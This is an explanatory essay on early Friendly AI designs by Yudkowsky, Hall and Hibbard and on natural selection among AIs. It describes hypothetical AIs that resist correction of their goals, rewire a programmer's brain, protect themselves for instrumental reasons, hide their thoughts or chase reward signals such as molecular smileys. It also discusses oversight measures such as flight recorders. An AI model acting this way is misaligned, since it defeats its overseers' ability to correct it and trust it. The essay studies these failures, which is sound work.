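# Early proposals for friendly superintelligence, and whether natural selection would act on AI

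## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Around 2000, a handful of researchers began to ask how a machine far more intelligent than people would behave, and how its makers could design it to be benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, named this project Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses the term for AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, from the point where a system can make real-world plans and however far it advances after that. A second question, which bears on the first, is whether natural selection would act on such machines as it does on living things, and lead them to favour their own survival and spread.

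A designer sets an AI's goals once, but selection would act on the copies, revised versions and rivals that come afterwards. If AIs that spend less effort on human welfare leave more successors, then after enough rounds most AIs would be less caring, even if the original design had no flaw and nobody wanted the change. *Technology will destroy human nature*, a post from the writer Kaj Sotala's website, makes this argument by comparison with Spiegelman's monsters, strands of RNA that shrank as biologists repeatedly copied them in a test tube, because shorter strands copied faster. In the same way, AIs that don't have to respect human life and property might outcompete AIs that protect people.

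Some researchers had proposed raising diverse populations of AIs that would interact and evolve, which Yudkowsky thought would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult". But he expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly and leave every rival behind. In that case, there would be no population for selection to act on, and the success of a benevolent design would depend on its own engineering.

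### Who was asking, and what they pictured

The starting point came from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) opens with the passage.

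The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, although they can do things that no individual can. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for instance. He left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious.

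Two others proposed ways of making such a machine good. In *Ethics for Machines*, J. Storrs Hall (2000) argued that orders to treat humans as a special case would not hold, because machines smarter than their makers would find the loopholes or reprogram themselves. He thought such machines would probably also want to build smarter robots of their own. Bill Hibbard distrusted fixed laws for a similar reason. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed machines whose basic emotion would be love for all humans, and warned against giving them any values that served their own interests.

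Yudkowsky's plan depended on a "seed AI", an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it, including its architecture. Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for the term and gave this definition in *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses its greater intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

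Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, pictured the loop starting slowly. Programmers would first write crude subsystems that already fit together as a complete but feeble mind. That mind could improve only small parts of itself, and only where the programmers supplied a clear measure of success. As it came to understand larger parts, it would take over more of the design. Full recursive self-improvement would arrive late, once the AI had considerable general intelligence, so a seed AI would not avoid the problem of building intelligence in the first place. The closest existing program was Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its rules of thumb were pieces of code, and some of them altered other rules, including the ones that did the altering. Eurisko discarded the many alterations that crashed, and it worked only in limited domains.

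Today's leading AI systems are made differently. Engineers write a learning procedure and choose the data and the measure of success, and the procedure adjusts the numerical weights of a very large neural network until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting skills and inclinations line by line or can read them off the weights as a programmer reads source code. Yudkowsky's plan assumed programmers who could design a goal system directly, whereas the developers of a trained network shape its goals indirectly, through training. Training is also a narrower kind of self-modification than a seed AI's. In an exchange preserved in Yudkowsky (2002), *Re: Seed AI milestones*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel treated self-modification like the human brain's, in which the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed, as a separate kind. An ordinary network in training changes in roughly that way.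 Not everyone around 2000 expected hand-written minds, however. Hibbard wanted machines that learn from reinforcement, and Bostrom preferred networks that learn as a child does over databases of facts entered by hand. Bostrom did think that backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust the weights, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it on vastly larger networks.

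### Supergoals and subgoals

A supergoal is a goal a system pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues only because it expects that to serve a supergoal. In chess the supergoal is to win. Pieces have no value of their own, as Yudkowsky points out, although IBM's chess computer Deep Blue counted them to judge how a game was going.

Yudkowsky illustrates the relation with numbers. Suppose an action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has a desirability of 8.94. The system chooses A by a margin of 14.81. If an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal with a desirability of 83% of that margin, or 12.29. If circumstances change and A's desirability falls to 19, the margin drops to 10.06 and E's desirability automatically drops to 8.35. If E stops leading to A altogether, its desirability falls to zero.

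An AI with a task to finish may work out that it cannot finish if someone switches it off, and may protect itself for that reason alone. MIRI expects nearly any superintelligent machine to have instrumental reasons like this one to protect itself and acquire resources. An animal fears death without making any such calculation. So self-protective behaviour alone is not a sign that natural selection has acted on a machine.

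### Natural selection

The usual test for natural selection comes from the American biologist Richard Lewontin. Darwin's scheme, according to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, embodies three principles:

1. Variation. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
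3. Heredity. Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject.

The wolf example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* shows how the conditions work together. Some wolves have longer legs than others, so they catch prey that the others would narrowly miss and raise more pups. Pups tend to inherit their parents' leg length, so the next generation has slightly longer legs on average, and the change adds up over many generations. This process requires heredity. If leg length depended only on what a wolf ate in its first year, long-legged wolves would still raise more pups, but those pups would not grow longer legs than any others.

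In a 1985 passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin requires offspring to resemble their parents in the trait, whereas his 1970 version requires them to resemble their parents in reproductive success. Resemblance in one usually comes with resemblance in the other, but not always, and with AI the exceptions might be frequent. For example, a new model could inherit its predecessor's eager manner but not its success if customers were tiring of eagerness.

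The same chapter treats Lewontin's summary as a conditional. If a population meets the three conditions, it should evolve, but whether it meets them has to be checked. Lewontin had all levels of biological organisation in mind, but the conditions don't mention genes or even life, so people can apply them to software. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a summary from an online AI safety textbook, does this briefly. It says that AIs differ from one another, that later AIs keep some traits of earlier ones because developers copy behaviour they like or new models learn from old ones, and that developers more often copy the models that seem more useful. It concludes that evolutionary pressures will probably apply to AI and would by default produce AIs adapted for their own reproduction. That outcome depends on much more than the three conditions, which don't specify how strong the selection is (biologists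 have a formula for this, the Price equation), which traits it favours, or who, if anyone, does the selecting.

### What natural selection is not

Directed evolution is a deliberate search in which an engineer, or an engineer's program, makes variants, tests them against a chosen measure and copies the best. The engineer can change the measure or stop the search. In natural selection nobody chooses a measure, and a variant spreads because it leaves more copies. Yudkowsky thought directed evolution might help with small, separate parts of an AI that have a clear performance score. But he still regarded it as design by trial, with unintelligent individual steps, and asked why anyone building an intelligence would settle for that.

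In domestication people also decide which variants to copy, but they need no formal search or explicit score. Dog breeders kept the dogs they liked. Much technological change works similarly. Hall remarked in a later lecture that when a machine works better, its design is more likely to go into the next generation of machines, and he gave steam engines as an example. Engineers and buyers make those choices. The boundary is not firm, because people can only choose by what they notice. If developers copy the models that *seem* useful, a model that is good at seeming useful will spread whether or not it is useful, and the developers will have lost some control over which models spread.

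Surviving once is different from repeated selection. Suppose ten companies each build an AI and nine of the companies fail. The remaining AI may have had some quality that the others lacked, but it would need successors that vary, and repeated rounds of sorting, to build up a new trait as the wolves built up long legs. Its survival also doesn't show that its qualities made the difference. An AI whose maker goes bankrupt over a bad property deal disappears with the company, whatever the AI's character. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that variants may reproduce at different rates even when the variation isn't the cause, and biologists call that kind of change drift.

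### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI will be "subject to evolution" can mean at least three things. One is that AIs will have the motives that natural selection gave animals, such as selfishness or an appetite for power. Another is that engineers will use evolution to build AI. A third is that populations of AIs will evolve once they exist.

The confusion goes back to the start of the debate. In the 1999 exchange about seed AI, a correspondent named Rob Harris dismissed the fear that such a machine would turn on humanity, and called the idea of seed AI analogous to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky objected and described a program that deliberately redesigns itself. The follow-up, which Yudkowsky quotes in a second *Re: seed AI* message, shows that Harris had thought "seed AI" was a fashionable name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software.

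Any of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Engineers could breed an AI by directed evolution and then run a single copy of it, so that no population forms. They could also write a program by hand, without an animal's motives, and sell it in a crowded market where some versions leave far more successors than others. Hall held something close to this last view in 2000, when he argued that people would design the robots and "the designs evolve memetically", as ideas do when people imitate one another. Hall could therefore be right even if a designed mind would lack an animal's selfishness, and market selection among AIs would not prove that any particular AI is selfish.

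## Friendliness as a property of the goal system

Yudkowsky held that selfishness comes from natural selection, not from intelligence as such. If so, a designed AI would have no selfish drives to hold in check. Its makers would instead have to give it the right goals, and it would have to keep those goals while it rewrote itself. He set out how this might work in his book *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute published in June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, had announced a first version that April, explaining that a planned "small subpaper" had taken eight months and grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the paper it belonged to.

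### What counts as Friendly

Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI concerns outward behaviour only. Inside, such an AI might work nothing like a friendly person.

Yudkowsky wrote that asking twenty futurists what Friendly behaviour is would get you twenty different answers, but he thought facts could settle some of the differences. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Yudkowsky adopted "volition-based Friendliness" as a working definition of Friendly behaviour. Under this definition, the AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that people don't want, should do something about these things when it sees them happening, and should try to fulfil people's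 requests.

He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved. He pointed out that a cautious accountant expects half the forecast traffic on a new toll bridge, but a cautious engineer expects ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He took the engineer's approach and assumed that the AI would reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, would have its own nanotechnology and could probably hide its thoughts if it tried. He also assumed that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical mistakes.

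If the programmers are wrong about ethics, a faithful list of their rules will be wrong too. Yudkowsky therefore cared less about the content of Friendliness than about building an AI that could learn it and would want to. Any intelligent machine has to learn things, so he thought the problem unique to Friendly AI was getting the machine to want to learn Friendliness.

### Subgoals with no force of their own

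In this design, Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal. The AI pursues everything else, including its own improvement, because it expects more Friendliness to result. A plan that doesn't lead to Friendliness has no desirability, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule the other goals.

Yudkowsky illustrates how easily an AI can drop a subgoal with an example in which the AI has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor, and wants to produce a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it observes that flashes of light come before loud noises. It becomes 80% confident that flashes cause noise, and expects that, if they do, a flash will work 95% of the time. Out of 100 possible worlds, the theory is right and a noise follows in 76, the theory is right but no noise follows in 4, and the theory is wrong in 20. When the AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing, only the 4 and the 20 remain,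 so its confidence falls to 4 in 24, or about 17%. A second failure lowers it to about 1%, and flashing the monitor is no longer worth the small effort. The AI stops without needing anything like pain or frustration, whereas a system that spread desirability by mere association would come to value the flashes themselves and keep producing them.

A subgoal can still persist through many failures if the AI has reason to expect them. Suppose the programmers tell the AI, with 98% confidence, that curiosity has a huge benefit but only about once in a thousand attempts. The AI would have to fail 8,483 times in a row before its confidence in that claim fell to 1%.

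Problems arise when programmers turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for the AI. For example, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might convert the solar system into computers and kill everyone. An AI that pursues the proof only because a person asked for it has a reason not to kill that person. It could still make a mistake by not looking far enough ahead, so Yudkowsky suggested quick checks, such as how much matter an action affects, to identify the actions that need careful prediction. But looking ahead won't help if the proof itself is the supergoal, because the programmers have given the AI their goal without their reasons for it.

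### Programmers' statements as evidence

A young AI can't see why curiosity or caution is useful, so its programmers have to tell it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what they type as evidence, like images from a camera, and to weigh it by Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information. Suppose the AI thinks an action is 90% likely to be Friendly, and a programmer types that it isn't. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the action is not Friendly in 10,000, and the programmer objects in 9,000 of those. In the other 90,000 worlds, the programmer objects by mistake in only 9. The objection therefore raises the probability that the action is not Friendly from 10% to 99.9%. The increase in this invented example depends on the AI's belief that programmers rarely object without cause.

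Programmers have to be honest for this to work. If they say 99% when the truth is 80%, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Writing a claim directly into the source code doesn't avoid this, because the AI will eventually realise who wrote the code. A deliberate lie does more damage than a mistake because it gives the AI reason to doubt everything else the same people say, including their claim to be reliable.

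That assurance is circular in any case. Yudkowsky didn't think the circularity was fatal, since the AI can test many of the programmers' statements against the world, but it limits how much the AI can trust them. If the AI has independent reasons to think there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers overstate everything, nothing they say can raise its confidence above 99.8%.

### Goals as hypotheses

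An AI can easily accept corrections to its subgoals, because it holds each one only as long as it predicts that the subgoal will serve a supergoal. Supergoals are harder to correct. Suppose an AI has three supergoals and regards them as correct by definition, and its programmers try to remove one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it refuses and only two if it agrees, so it refuses.

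Yudkowsky illustrates this with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy." In the first, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, who protests that this isn't what he meant by love. The AI has no reason to care, because a revised goal would produce fewer copies.

In the second dialogue, the programmers have added a higher goal that makes the AI accept corrections. The AI drops the copying plan at once and concludes that its real aim must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals. The most thorough way to achieve this is to rewire the programmer's brain, so the added goal also gives the AI a motive to tamper with the person correcting it.

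Yudkowsky hoped to avoid both outcomes with what he called external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its stated supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself. If the AI keeps its description of Friendliness in a file and aims at whatever the file contains, it can succeed by putting something easy in the file. If it aims at the file's present contents, it won't cheat in that way, but it will resist every improvement. If it aims at the thing that the contents describe, perhaps inaccurately, it has no reason to do either, because editing the file wouldn't change Friendliness, just as editing a description of the sky wouldn't change the sky.

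The AI's uncertainty about Friendliness gives it a reason to listen to its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually applies equally to every plan and doesn't affect the AI's choice, unless one of the plans would cut the AI off from its programmers. An AI that can't decide between two descriptions might have a 50% chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90% chance if it asks, so it has a reason to keep the programmers available to answer.

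Attaching a number to each goal and calling it a probability is not enough. If certain events or signals just push the numbers up and down, those triggers become the AI's real target, and it again has a reason to rewire brains to produce them.

### The reasons behind the judgements

Eventually the AI will ask how its programmers know what is Friendly. Yudkowsky wanted it to learn both their judgements and the causes of those judgements, which he called shapers. Suppose someone proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much as everyone else's. Most listeners would want a reason, and would not accept "I'd be happier that way". If the speaker added that these people give 90% of all mime performances, the listeners might ask whether that was true and why it mattered. Their reaction comes from a belief in moral equality, which in turn comes from an expectation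 that anyone who receives different treatment must differ in some way that justifies it. Both are shapers, and an AI that had learned them could reject the same proposal about the letter Q without further instruction.

The AI could also correct its programmers' moral judgments. If a programmer judges an action moral based on a sound principle and a false belief, the AI can keep the principle, correct the belief and reach a different verdict.

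People often feel sure that something is wrong without knowing all their reasons. The programmers can mark such a judgement as an anchor, a request that the AI look for the causes of the judgement itself. If the argument they gave turns out to be bad, the AI doesn't reject the judgement too, because it still allows for a good reason that nobody has put into words. The causes lie in somebody's mind, and Yudkowsky noted that a superintelligence could in theory find them with a harmless brain scan.

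In the last layer, causal validity semantics, the AI examines the origins of everything in it, including its source code. It treats a line of code only as evidence that a programmer once thought the line was a good idea. Programmers could give such an AI a craving for ice cream by writing one into the code only if telling it that they thought it should have one would have worked just as well. The AI aims for its goals to have valid causes rather than to protect its present goals or code, so it can revise a goal that came from habit or from a programmer's lie.

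Yudkowsky thought this layer had to be in place before the AI could modify itself, because without it the AI might never properly accept a better account of where its goals come from. In a footnote he imagines an AI that gives its programmers' account only a 10% chance of being right but has no alternative. It would behave exactly as if it believed them, possibly forever, and its doubt might spoil its cooperation with them.

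The AI in the third dialogue has causal validity semantics. It understands that the programmer's words matter because a sane programmer is usually a good guide to what an idealistic person would want, and that his later statements probably reflect better information. It no longer has a motive to rewire his brain, and it readily agrees to revise its goals, although it has already transformed the Midwest by then.

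### Safeguards that the AI accepts

An AI that can rewrite itself can remove any restriction it disagrees with, so Yudkowsky proposed only safeguards that a Friendly AI would agree to. He argued that a young AI with no bias in its own favour should judge itself as it would any other new and untested machine, and conclude that it needs watching.

An ethical injunction is a rule without exceptions, which the AI adopts because a decision to break it is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, the AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. Hiding could be right in some cases, such as when the programmers are about to damage its goals by mistake. But an AI that believes it is in such a case is more likely to have gone wrong itself.

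Yudkowsky admitted that an AI that had gone wrong might ignore the rule, and that one still willing to obey it might not need it. The rule is useful mainly because an AI that accepts it will, while its goals are still good, help build defences against later versions of itself. He also expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to outgrow the rule, which raises the question of how it could tell that it had. He thought it "probably safe" to let the rule lapse once the AI had passed human intelligence by a healthy margin, because an AI would not share the human temptation to overrate itself. That answer depends on the claim that evolution produced such biases.

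Wisdom tournaments would test whether the AI could cope with problems nobody had foreseen. The AI works out how it would have handled a known problem without the safeguards or knowledge that solved it. If it would have failed, it looks for a general method it could plausibly have had at the time. Harder rounds might add unreliable hardware, false moral teaching and even an instinct to kill. A realistic simulation of a hostile AI could itself be dangerous, and Yudkowsky was "not quite sure how to get around this problem". His best idea was to put a "shadowself" inside two layers of protection and let the real AI see its every thought. If the inner layer failed, the AI should stop the tournaments, perhaps for good.

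By the fourth dialogue, the AI has ethical injunctions and has been through several tournaments, and its external reference semantics are better integrated with the rest of its goal system. It still concludes that it should probably turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But it knows that it has had goals wrong before, and that a ten-second delay does far less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake. So it asks the programmer, who says no. The AI's idea of love is still as wrong as it was at the start, but the added safeguards let someone correct it in time.

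Yudkowsky proposes a flight recorder in case an AI goes wrong and conceals it. The recorder requires fully deterministic hardware and a tamper-proof record of every input, timed to the nearest tick of the computer's clock. Investigators could then reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and search for the moment it decided to hide something. A deceptive AI would therefore have to defeat both existing analysis tools and any invented later.

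To check the AI's whole history, investigators need as much computing as it has used since it began, so checking a three-year-old project might take three years. They also have to build their tools without help from the AI. Yudkowsky expected only very well-funded projects to manage this, and he didn't expect his own institute to have the money at the outset. He also thought a recorder would do far more to relieve anxiety than to reduce risk.

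In a less demanding version, part of the AI would write a readable summary of its thoughts to a record that the AI could not alter. This works only if an intention to hide something shows up in the summary before the AI acts on it. It is hard to be sure of that with a trained neural network, because nobody can read its weights like source code.

### The policy

Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and relinquishment (giving up a dangerous technology altogether). He favoured selective support for projects that took Friendliness seriously.

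The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* compares AI with other advancing technologies and with the growth of computing power, according to Alex_Altair's wiki entry of the same title. Friendliness depends on good architecture and deep understanding, which faster computers don't provide. But with powerful enough computers, programmers who understand less can build some kind of AI by brute force. Better hardware therefore makes AI easier to build relative to Friendly AI. AI also differs from other powerful technologies in that its makers can give it a conscience, and a Friendly AI could help people with later problems.

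If this is right, delay is risky, because careless projects gain more from each new generation of computers than careful ones do. But the argument assumes that hardware keeps improving during the delay, so it is much weaker against rules that also limit computing power.

### Whether the AI could find the right values

Yudkowsky says the AI needs some correct values in order to find the rest, just as a seed AI needs some working code before it can improve its code. The AI has to start out believing that altruism is good and that rationalisation, inventing reasons for what one already wants, is bad. It also has to accept its programmers as a source of information about Friendliness. He concedes that this is circular, since the goal system evaluates itself, but argues that an AI designed for self-examination would have no reason to judge itself leniently.

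The comparison with code is limited because an AI can notice that code runs slowly or gives wrong answers whatever its goals are. It can check a belief about the sky by looking at the sky, but it can check a belief about Friendliness only by looking at what people say and how they reason, and it needs some standard for deciding which of them to trust. That standard comes from the values it started with. A consistently selfish AI could examine itself just as honestly and approve of what it found. Self-examination can remove contradictions and factual errors, but it can't show that the starting values were good. Yudkowsky's design reduces what the programmers have to get right from a complete morality to a few broad principles and a method, but they still have to get those right without the AI's help.

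Correction poses a similar difficulty. The AI listens to its programmers because it is uncertain, so once it believes it understands Friendliness better than they do, it gains little by asking them. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen eventually, because he wanted an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong. But an AI with misplaced confidence would also stop listening, and its programmers might not be able to tell it apart from one that was right.

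Yudkowsky argues that AIs from different teams would at least partly converge on the same values. People who have to defend a moral judgement appeal to reasons that their listeners share, and the harder someone presses them, the more general the reasons become. Many of these reasons rest on facts, or on ways of thinking common to all humans, so two AIs that learned the reasons of two different people should end up closer together than the people are. If both teachers wanted a Friendliness that didn't depend on who taught it, he thought the two AIs would "quite probably" be identical.

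A case from Yudkowsky's own book makes that doubtful. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, nobody may interfere with a citizen without consent, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky wonders in his notes why the citizen didn't authorise it in advance. Two AIs could both value free choice and the relief of unwanted suffering, agree on all the facts, and still disagree about whether to step in. Yudkowsky regards such questions as "fine detail" and expects most of them to come down to individual choice. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from humans sharing many of their reasons. He hopes for complete convergence, but his argument supports only partial convergence.

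The philosopher Colin Allen made a more practical criticism in 2012, in reply to a later and shorter essay by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI. He compared its advice to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is correct but of no practical use. Allen wrote that engineers choose an existing platform as well as a target, then improve the platform through cycles of testing. He asked where someone who hoped to program Friendly AI should begin. Yudkowsky had written that programmers need only the mathematics of Bayesian probability to build an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets. Allen asked whether the same mathematics could be used to discover "nice" AI, and if not, why not.

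The charge of vagueness fits the 2001 book less well, because the book describes the goal system at length. But the system was meant for a machine that already forms concepts, makes plans and understands its own code, and nobody had such a machine to test it on. Allen added that the dangers probably depend on how an AI is built. One built on explicit, top-down reasoning might fail in different ways from one that grew out of implicit, bottom-up processes. Developers have since mostly taken the bottom-up approach, which leaves no obvious place to write in Yudkowsky's layers.

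## Other early answers: evolved morality, trained emotions and a chosen final goal

Yudkowsky's 2001 design relied on programmers to write a goal system that could find the right values. A year earlier, Hall had started from the human conscience, a working example that nobody designed. He wanted researchers to find out how it works and build something like it into machines.

### Hall's evolved morality

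Hall thinks children absorb a moral code much as they learn the grammar around them, because their brains are ready for it. Codes differ between cultures, but only within biological limits. A code's main function is to make people act against their own interest and common sense. Groups need this because what is best for each member is often bad for the group as a whole, and because people without science couldn't foresee many effects of their actions.

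Hall supposes that moral rules could even begin at random. Groups whose rules happen to help them will grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, so the rules spread. Genes for following rules and punishing rule-breakers spread too. A code can therefore contain lessons that no member of the group has worked out, or as Hall puts it, "the codes are smarter than the people are". He distrusts attempts to redesign morality from first principles, because people usually start by shifting it towards their own interests.

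Hall expected machines to evade orders to spare humans because such orders do nothing for the machine. He thought a conscience would be useful to the machine itself, since AIs that deal with one another will face the same conflicts between individual and common interest that people do, and they won't be able to foresee everything either. He expected AIs to see the need for a conscience and be grateful for it. They might evolve one without help, but only after many societies of AIs had wasted themselves in fighting, and Hall didn't want to wait for that.

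A moral code that helps a society of AIs prosper protects humans only if humans count as members. Hall argues that moral codes tend to become more inclusive, since groups that merge gain trade and security, but only if competition for resources and similar pressures are not too strong. That condition could easily fail, because humans might have little to offer much more capable machines while using land and energy that the machines could use.

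Peter Voss, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute (a nanotechnology organisation), objected in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* that Hall confuses description with prescription and never clearly defines or justifies his underlying goal of "group dynamism". He also faulted Hall for condemning self-interest and for rejecting a morality derived from reason. The objection about prescription is serious. Hall treats the fitness or dynamism of a society as its general good and counts military power among the ways a society can prosper, so a brutal empire could do well by his measure. His theory might explain why people have consciences, but it doesn't show that we should put a conscience formed this way into a machine.

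### Why AIs might become better than people

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, Hall predicts that AIs will probably become more moral than humans. He doubts that a single AI will suddenly become far more capable than everyone else, because the first AI as capable as a human computer scientist would add one scientist to a field that already has many. He therefore expects about a decade between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people, with many AIs of different kinds in the meantime.

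Hall argues that honesty would be an advantage in such a world. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run tournaments between simple programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and a program that cooperated with other cooperators did well. AIs could keep track of far more partners than people can, and could perhaps prove their good faith by letting others inspect their code. An AI that expects to live indefinitely would also have to keep any crime hidden for that long. Hall adds that AIs could inherit the experience of earlier AIs directly, and that their makers could leave out the deference to authority that leads people to do terrible things under orders.

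His historical evidence is that human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, while people have gone from small tribes in near-constant war to largely peaceful societies that span continents. He concludes that people became better mostly because they became smarter. He thinks AIs should be able to improve further, because they would consist entirely of human ideas, without humans' animal inheritance. He worries that they might refuse to deal with people, who would be the least honest and most selfish thinking creatures.

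Hall also relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys. If you give him 12 widgets for his 8 doohickeys, you end up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Hall infers that AIs will continue to benefit from trading with people.

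But the example compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone, and leaves out the option of taking his workshop and using it to make widgets eight times as fast. Hall himself gives a motive for taking it, since he points out that any agent with a goal does better if it controls a resource than if another agent uses it for something else. He also admits that AIs could differ in ability much more than people do, which might remove the pressure to return favours, and that corporate AIs will almost certainly start out self-interested. His optimism depends on AIs staying close enough in strength to need one another's cooperation.

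Hall expects evolution to act on AIs whether or not people want it to. Over time, most AIs should have motives that lead to more AIs like them, though a motive to be useful enough that people buy more copies would be sufficient. To predict which good qualities will last, he borrows the mathematical idea of an invariant, a property that stays the same while the thing changes. An AI that understands economics and game theory is unlikely to see forgetting them as an improvement, and one that can guarantee its promises would keep that ability because it is so valuable. He also includes enlightened self-interest among these lasting qualities, because a community can't easily punish or reward a creature that doesn't care what happens to itself.

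### Hibbard's trained emotions

Hibbard takes the opposite view of self-interest. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he allows a machine to care about itself only as far as this helps it serve people. For example, it might want to predict the world more accurately because better predictions let it make people happier. He prefers emotions to laws because laws are ambiguous and need judges. If the machine judges its own case, the law is no safeguard, and if people judge it, the complexity of the machine's problems will overwhelm them.

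Hibbard uses "emotion" to mean whatever rewards or punishes behaviour during learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and comes to repeat those that earn reward. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Those machines would also learn to predict future happiness and value it. He warned against rewarding them for average happiness, because the average rises when unhappy people die. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

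In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) replaced momentary happiness with long-term satisfaction with life, so that machines would not pander to people's immediate pleasures. He wanted machines to give priority to the least happy people. A dead person would still count as maximally unhappy, so that machines would have no incentive to kill miserable people. Hibbard saw that a machine might then spend all its effort on someone who could not be consoled, but he hoped that a superintelligence would never meet such a case.

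Companies and armies would want machines that valued profit or victory, so Hibbard wanted the law to control which motives anyone could build in. He compared this to safety rules for cars and household chemicals. He also called for a public movement, international treaties and public funding to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones. He thought a ban would fail because people would not give up the prospect of wealth without work. Regulated superintelligent machines could also help detect the illegal ones.

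### The smiling-faces dispute

In a 2003 exchange about Hibbard's plan, Yudkowsky argued that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness could get its reward from vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He said the plan would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people. Hibbard answered that this described a crude reflex, and that an intelligent mind would learn that people's happiness depends on things like family, food, freedom and friends. For example, he liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

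The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he quoted the 2001 proposal and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

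Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell human smiles from molecular smileys, but questioned whether it would put them in different classes. If its training examples included three smiles, marked as good, and various dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad, a rule that counted only human smiles as good would fit them all, and so would a rule that also counted molecular smileys. The examples wouldn't show which rule the programmers intended. He illustrated this with a well-known story, which may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy days instead. A network of any size would have made the same mistake with the same photographs.

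Correction might also come too late. While the AI is weak, Yudkowsky wrote, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody has a chance to mark them as bad. Once it can make them, the reward from filling a galaxy with smileys outweighs the frowns of any number of programmers.

By then Hibbard had changed his design. He pointed Yudkowsky to a 2004 paper in which one set of learning processes keeps relearning what humans and their happiness look like, and is rewarded when people agree with it. A second set learns how to act, with human happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because tiny molecular loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" could stand in for people's agreement. Hibbard told him that people understand one another because they largely agree on how to classify things, and that an intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn their consensus, including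 that a molecular smiley is clearly not a human.

Hibbard's reply is a good answer to the claim that an AI could not learn the concept of happiness, but it is weaker on the AI's motives. An AI may know exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue whatever triggers its reward, because its training made it do so. His design needs the learned concept to control the reward before the AI can interfere with either, and to keep control afterwards.

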